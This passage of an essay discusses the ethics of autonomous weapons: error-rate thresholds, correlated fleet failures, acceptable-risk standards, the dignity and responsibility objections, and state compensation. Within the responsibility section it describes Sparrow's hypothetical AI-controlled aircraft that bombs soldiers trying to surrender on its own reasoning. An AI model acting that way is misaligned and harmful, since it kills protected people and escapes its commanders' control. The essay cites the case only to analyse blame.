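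This rule assumes that the drone must attack now or not at all. If it can circle for another minute and see the object more clearly, waiting may be better even at 97%. A single ratio also treats an attack on an empty truck and an attack on a full school bus as equally bad. An army could set a higher ratio for buses, but the drone could apply it only if its network recognised the bus, and then it probably wouldn't attack.

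### Whose lives the ratio counts

A ratio of 20 to 1 can come from counting lives. For example, a mistaken attack might kill four civilians on average, and every five missed tanks might kill one of the army's own soldiers, or 0.2 per tank. If every life counts equally, the ratio is 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20. If the army counts one of its soldiers as much as two enemy civilians, the ratio falls to 10 and the cut-off to 90.9%. If it counts one civilian as much as two soldiers, the ratio rises to 40 and the cut-off to 97.6%. Researchers could in principle estimate the numbers of deaths, but they cannot measure how much a soldier's life should count against a civilian's.

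Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin proposed in 2005 that soldiers may sometimes protect themselves with tactics that put civilians on the other side at greater risk. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer, among others, rejected the idea. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of some autonomous weapons but agree with the critics. In their view, a weapon that saves the attacker's soldiers must also make the other side's civilians safer.

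In practice, the choice of how to weigh errors may fall to whoever sets the weapon's firing threshold, perhaps an engineer at the manufacturer or a commander whose troops are under fire. The civilians who would suffer from the mistakes have no say. A government could set and publish minimum ratios in advance for weighing mistaken strikes against missed targets. This would stop a frightened unit from lowering them and let outsiders debate them. The government would need more than one ratio, because missing a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a city is far worse than missing a parked truck.

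### One flaw in a thousand drones

Two armies can expect the same number of mistakes and still face very different dangers. If a thousand crews each make one attack, with a 2% error rate and independent errors, they will make about 20 mistakes, usually between 11 and 29. A thousand drones might instead share a model with a flaw that makes them attack the wrong object in 2% of conditions. If they are all sent out in the same conditions, they will also make 20 mistakes on average, but there is a 98% chance that they make none and a 2% chance that they make a thousand.

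*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives an example of a shared flaw unrelated to targeting. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down. Testers had not discovered how the software would react to the date line, even though its location was well known.

Scharre thinks armies should consider a weapon's damage potential, meaning the harm it could do between starting to fail and being stopped. This depends on the weapon's warhead, ammunition, range and speed, and on how long people take to intervene. He compares weapons that could use the same device to find enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so an aircrew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours before it dives into a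 radar and destroys itself. A hypothetical autonomous drone with several missiles might search for 8 to 24 hours.

A HARM, a Harpy and the drone might all misidentify the same share of the radars they examine but do different amounts of harm. If the device mistakes civilian radars for military ones, a HARM can hit at most one of them, and only if it lies in the missile's narrow field of view. A Harpy can also hit at most one, but it is more likely to come across one, and the crew may be unable to recall other Harpies already in the air. The drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles.

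Scharre calculates a fleet's damage potential by adding up that of all the identical weapons operating at once. The total depends heavily on timing. Suppose a thousand flawed drones take off at a steady rate over ten hours and attack almost immediately, and commanders need half an hour to notice the problem and halt the launches. About 50 drones will have attacked by then. If the drones all take off within ten minutes instead, all 1,000 will have attacked before commanders can halt the launches.

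Half an hour may be optimistic. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre describes, operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. They had about 2,000 alarms in the control room, and some of the indicators were wrong.

Scharre argues that thousands of people are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake, because people differ. This is a good argument about recognising targets, but it is weaker for mistakes made by headquarters. If headquarters has listed a hospital as a barracks, every crew may attack it. Shared software also has an advantage once someone finds the flaw, because engineers can correct every copy faster than an army can retrain a thousand crews.

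A thousand mistakes in one day can be worse than 20 a day for 50 days, even if the same number of people die. Local hospitals could not cope with so many wounded at once, and the enemy might take the attacks for a deliberate massacre and retaliate. An army can reduce this danger by staggering its launches and limiting how many copies of one model fly at a time. It could also use several models, though these may still make some of the same errors.

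Scharre also considers attacks that would not appear in any table of errors. During a tense stand-off, an autonomous drone on patrol might correctly identify an enemy warship and attack it even though no human wanted to start fighting. The expected harm from such an attack includes any war that follows.

### Fewer mistakes per attack, more mistakes in all

An army that makes 1,000 attacks with a 5% error rate makes 50 mistakes. If drones cut the rate to 2% but the army makes 5,000 attacks, it makes 100 mistakes. At the 2% rate, it could make up to 2,500 attacks without making more mistakes than before.

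Weighting the two kinds of error by a fixed ratio can still favour the larger campaign. If one mistake is as bad as 20 missed targets, the 50 mistakes in the smaller campaign are as bad as 1,000 missed targets. This outweighs the 950 lawful targets the army hits, so it would have done better not to attack. In the larger campaign, the 100 mistakes are as bad as 2,000 missed targets, but the army hits 4,900. By this calculation the larger campaign is clearly worthwhile, even though it is twice as dangerous for civilians. A general could therefore prefer the larger campaign and a villager the smaller one, even if they agree on all these numbers.

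The calculation assumes that all targets are equally valuable, but armies tend to attack the most important ones first. The last 4,000 attacks hit 3,920 lawful targets and cause 80 mistakes, which are as bad as 1,600 missed targets. If those later targets are less than about 41% as valuable as the earlier ones, the extra attacks do more harm than good.

An officer using Project Maven expected to approve 80 targets an hour instead of 30. At that rate, the error rate would have to fall by more than 62% to keep the number of mistakes per hour from rising. Faster attacks may shorten some wars and so save civilians, but an army can't assume this about the war it is fighting.

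The total harm from errors also depends on the number of wars. Simpson and Müller take seriously the worry that governments will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. A weapon that halved the mistakes in each war would save no civilians overall if it led to twice as many wars of the same size.

### What error rate is acceptable

People who discuss acceptable error rates use several standards, and an invented case shows how they differ. Soldiers making 1,000 attacks would mistakenly hit 40 civilian vehicles, all of them farm trucks in bad light near the fighting. A drone making as many attacks would hit only 20, but ten of those would be school buses in full daylight. The shadows of roadside trees would make the network classify the buses as rocket launchers, a mistake no soldier would make.

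One standard, parity, requires that a weapon make mistakes no more often than the people it replaces. The drone easily meets this standard. The argument for parity is that under a stricter rule, soldiers would go on killing people whom the machine would have spared, in this case through 20 more mistaken attacks.

In *Robots and Respect*, Robert Sparrow (2016) thinks that comparing the weapons' error rates with those of humans may be entirely wrong. He imagines a soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters. The soldier couldn't defend this by pointing out that other soldiers kill three. Sparrow suggests that the right standard might be perfection when innocent lives are at stake. We can reasonably expect that of people, even though they seldom achieve it, but not of a machine that we know will make mistakes.

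Sparrow's example is persuasive largely because of the words "deliberately or negligently". A soldier who takes every reasonable precaution and still misidentifies a truck has done nothing comparable. A general who sends out a thousand tired conscripts also knows that some will shoot the wrong people, so requiring perfection would rule out human armies as well. Sparrow does show that doing better than a bad record doesn't excuse a preventable mistake.

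A stricter standard is clear superiority, which requires a weapon to make, say, half or a tenth as many mistakes as people. The margin allows for errors in testing and for an army that attacks more often once it has the drone. It also allows for faults that testers haven't found, which a network that confuses a bus with a rocket launcher probably has. The drone just meets a requirement of half but fails a requirement of a tenth. If the army waits for a drone that makes a tenth as many mistakes as soldiers, its soldiers will make 20 avoidable mistakes in every 1,000 attacks while it waits. The margin should therefore depend on the risks. For example, an army that expects to attack three times as often needs a drone with less than a third of the soldiers' error rate.

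Safety engineers often require a risk to be as low as reasonably achievable, a phrase best known from radiation protection. By this standard, it matters whether anyone can fix the problem with the buses. If a week of retraining would remove it, using the drone as it is would be unacceptable, even though the drone makes half as many mistakes as soldiers. This is an advantage over parity and clear superiority, which a drone can meet despite a fault that its makers know about and could cheaply repair. The standard's weakness is that it sets no upper limit on risk, so a drone that hit the wrong vehicle 30% of the time would pass if nobody could improve it.

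### Tolerance levels

Simpson and Müller set the upper limit with an idea from engineering, the tolerance level, which is the degree of reliability that people may demand of a system given its value, its cost, and who suffers if it fails. A bridge might have to last 100 years, withstand temperatures from −20 to 50 °C and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. If a 7-ton truck brings it down, the driver is responsible. If it fails because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and probably so is the inspector. If a once-in-300-years flood washes it away, possibly nobody is responsible, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

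For an autonomous weapon, they set the level by whichever of two conditions is stricter:

1. The weapon must leave the other side's civilians at less risk of wrongful death than an army made up only of people would.
2. The risk must be as low as is technologically feasible.

The comparison covers the risk from all the army's operations, so the number of attacks matters. A drone that makes fewer mistakes per attack fails the comparison if the army then attacks so often that civilians are in more danger than before.

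Simpson and Müller also care about how a policy distributes risk. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves the risk for everyone, and 20 die. Another cuts it to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, and 11 die. The second policy saves more lives, but Simpson and Müller object to it because it makes some people less safe to benefit others. They think autonomous weapons can avoid this objection because the attacker's soldiers would face no risk and the other side's civilians would face less than before. Nobody would be less safe, although the gains would be unequal.

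The drone in the valley doesn't fit that description. Suppose 9,000 adults there use farm trucks, 1,000 children ride the buses, and each mistaken attack kills one person. With soldiers, an adult's risk is 1 in 225 and a child's is zero. With the drone, the adult's risk falls to 1 in 900 and the child's rises to 1 in 100. The risk to civilians as a whole has halved, so the drone meets the first condition as Simpson and Müller word it, but by their own reasoning about fairness they ought to object to its use. The condition would be better if it protected each identifiable group of civilians. The army could then use the drone only after repairing the fault or keeping the drone away from the bus routes.

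Another difficulty is choosing the baseline against which to compare the weapon's risks. Simpson and Müller compare the weapon to a dam that protects villagers from floods. The villagers now face a small risk that the dam will collapse, but they are safer overall. Floods are natural, however, whereas the danger that the weapon is supposed to reduce comes from the army using it. Sparrow makes a similar objection to the claim that civilians would consent to such weapons. He argues that an army coerces civilians when it offers them a choice between its robots and its more dangerous soldiers, even if they sensibly choose the robots.

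The baseline still seems right if a country has good reason to fight and would otherwise send soldiers. If it would otherwise not attack at all, the drone fails the first condition no matter how accurate it is.

With that caveat and protection for each group, Simpson and Müller's standard is the best of those considered here. Under it, preventable faults are unacceptable, and a bad weapon doesn't pass merely because nobody can build a better one. The standard is hard to apply, because an army would have to know its soldiers' error rate, which armies hardly ever measure, and predict how often it will attack.

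### The law of war sets no error rate

The law of war sets no acceptable error rate for weapons or for people, and no percentage threshold for doubt about a single target.

A weapon's error rate still matters legally, because it is evidence of what its users could expect. If a commander knows that 30% of a drone's attacks in towns are mistaken, sending it into a town would almost certainly be unlawful. But a low rate doesn't entitle anyone to a certain number of mistakes. A commander whose drones have made no mistakes all year must still call off an attack if he notices that the target is a school bus.

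States could agree on a maximum error rate in a treaty. They would have to specify the test conditions, or an army could test its drones in a desert and use them in a city. They would also have to make clear that meeting the limit doesn't excuse an avoidable mistake.

### The objection from dignity

For some critics, no error rate would be low enough. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that the law of war and human rights law implicitly require human judgement before anyone takes a life. He thinks people therefore have a duty not to let a machine start an attack unless a person has decided that this particular use of force is legitimate. His objection applies to attacks on correctly identified enemy soldiers as well as mistaken attacks on civilians, so reducing errors would not resolve it.

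Asaro's opponents can reply that a person does make a judgement when launching the weapon, and that armies have long accepted weapons whose users don't consider each victim. An artillery crew firing at a trench doesn't decide separately about every soldier in it. If the law required a separate decision each time, some automatic guns on warships would also be illegal, at least when they shoot at crewed aircraft, and few governments believe they are.

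In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow looks to the philosopher Thomas Nagel for a deeper reason. Nagel held that even in war, people must treat their enemies as persons, so that whatever they do to someone expresses an attitude towards that individual. Sparrow says this relationship appears to be missing when a machine picks the target, because in a sense nobody decides whether the target should die.

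Sparrow then raises a strong objection to his own argument, which is that the officer who launches the weapon might be the one who kills, with the robot as a tool. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates 1,000 kilometres away doesn't know who is there either, and most people don't think this alone makes the missile immoral.

Sparrow therefore falls back on the argument that using robots to kill people expresses contempt for their humanity. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead person no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows such contempt. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He interprets this hostility as a widespread belief that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. He admits that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics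 of these weapons might like, but thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

Simpson and Müller reply that conventions change. People were reluctant to use self-checkout machines but soon got used to them, and hardly anyone now thinks killing with artillery is more disrespectful than killing face to face. They expect the horror of robots to fade in the same way. The artillery comparison is better than the self-checkout one, which is weak because it doesn't involve killing. But public disgust at chemical weapons has lasted for a century and helped get them banned.

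Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, call the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory and argue that it can't support a moral difference between them. In his reply, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. He concedes that it is hard to base this idea on the weapons' effects, because even anti-personnel mines can be used to guard a marked site fenced off from civilians.

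Heller's more practical reply is that objections based on dignity would forbid autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic accept that their objection doesn't depend on results. They say a machine can't understand what it means to take a life, so it makes no sense to judge it by the same standards of effectiveness as a person.

If the only choice in the valley were between soldiers and a repaired drone that made ten mistakes, rejecting the drone for the sake of dignity would mean accepting 30 more mistaken attacks. Many of the people at risk would presumably prefer the drone. But armies usually have other choices, such as giving soldiers better cameras and stricter orders. If those bring the soldiers' error rate close to the drone's, respecting dignity would lead to few additional deaths. The dignity objection is also much stronger against weapons that hunt people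 than against those that shoot down missiles.

### The objection from responsibility

Another objection is that nobody may be responsible when a machine kills the wrong people. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004. If a machine adapts its behaviour to its surroundings, its makers and users can't fully predict what it will do, so he doubted anyone could fairly blame them for it.

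Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too much trouble. If a person had done this, prosecutors would charge them with a war crime. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the designers, who built the machine to make its own choices, or the commander, who didn't order the bombing. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer. His argument runs as follows:

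1. A war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.
2. For deaths that these machines cause, nobody can be.
3. So it is wrong to use them.

Sparrow defends the first premise by saying that the dead deserve at least this much respect, and that their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's responsibility, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes that the typical result.

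Simpson and Müller dispute the second premise. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, abducted children and made them fight. The children may not be fully responsible for the killings they committed, but that doesn't excuse Kony, who armed them knowing what was likely to happen. In the same way, commanders and politicians who send out a machine that can't be trusted with a weapon are responsible for what it does.

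The reply is convincing for reckless uses. It also matters that Sparrow's imaginary aircraft has reasons of its own and something like desires and beliefs. He says that weapons which merely pursue a target without supervision raise no new ethical questions. A network that classifies a bus as a rocket launcher is much closer to those weapons than to his aircraft. Matthias's version of the problem, rather than Sparrow's, applies to today's adaptive weapons because it requires only unpredictability.

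Simpson and Müller admit that a smaller responsibility gap remains. Engineers are to blame if they build a weapon that falls short of the tolerance level, officials if they fail to regulate it, and commanders if they use it outside its limits. If they all do their jobs and the weapon still kills a civilian, there may be nobody to blame. It can also be impossible to tell from one death whether the weapon met the tolerance level. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, a single patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug exceeds that rate.

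Measuring error rates helps to assign responsibility as well as to choose weapons. Without a measured rate, everyone involved in a mistaken attack can blame the machine. A commander who has read that 30% of a drone's attacks in towns are mistaken can't claim afterwards that such an attack was unforeseeable.

### Blameless mistakes and who pays for them

An error rate counts a blameless malfunction the same as a soldier's careless mistake. Many people think the careless mistake is worse, because the soldier wronged the victim as well as killing them. If so, a drone with a 2% error rate might be preferable to soldiers with the same rate, as long as its mistakes were blameless and many of theirs were not. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, adds that young soldiers now carry much of the guilt for a country's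 wars. Guilt is bad for the guilty, so reliable machines would spare these soldiers some harm.

Critics can use the distinction between culpable and blameless errors to argue against learning-based weapons. When a careless soldier kills a family, the relatives may see a trial, and other soldiers have a reason to take more care. After a blameless malfunction, nobody apologises or is punished. It also matters little to the relatives whether the killer was careless, since the dead had the same right not to be attacked. Fewer culpable mistakes do not comfort them if the total number of errors stays the same, which is another reason to count errors separately from blame.

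Criminal law can do little about blameless mistakes. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, imagines an autonomous submarine weapon that is meant to attack enemy warships but sinks a cruise ship. If nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, nobody can be convicted of a war crime, and Crootof thinks nobody should be. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that intent, knowledge or recklessness is especially hard to prove when a weapon's behaviour is unpredictable because it learns, misreads its sensors or breaks down.

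Crootof proposes making states pay for serious violations of the law of war, which she calls "war torts". In most legal systems, tort law lets people claim compensation for harm that isn't a crime. She points out that it developed during the Industrial Revolution, when new machines were injuring many people whom nobody meant to hurt. She makes a case for strict liability, under which victims wouldn't have to prove that anyone was at fault. The law blog Rethinking SLIC also notes that tort law and state responsibility don't require the guilty mind that criminal law does.

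The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted rules in 2001 that make a state responsible when it breaches an international obligation (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). But lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target is a breach. If it isn't, the state owes the victims nothing. Crootof (2022) argues that this gap exists for every kind of weapon, because no one is liable for lawful, unintended harm to civilians.

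Strict liability is a good answer to the complaint that nobody pays. It is only a partial answer to Sparrow, who wants someone to accept moral responsibility for a death, which a ministry's payment doesn't do. It could also lead officials to approve attacks too readily if they treated the payment as a price. Suppose a state pays $200,000 for each mistaken attack and values a destroyed tank at $1 million. An official who counted only money would use a cost ratio of 0.2 and approve an attack whenever the chance of a tank was above 17%. The limits on acceptable error therefore have to stay in place even when states pay compensation.

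Governments have shown little enthusiasm for such schemes. Crootof notes that they have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on compensation for cross-border environmental damage, but that few have come into force. A state could act alone by promising by law to compensate the victims of every mistaken attack by its autonomous weapons. To keep that promise, it would have to investigate what those weapons hit, including in places its troops never reach.
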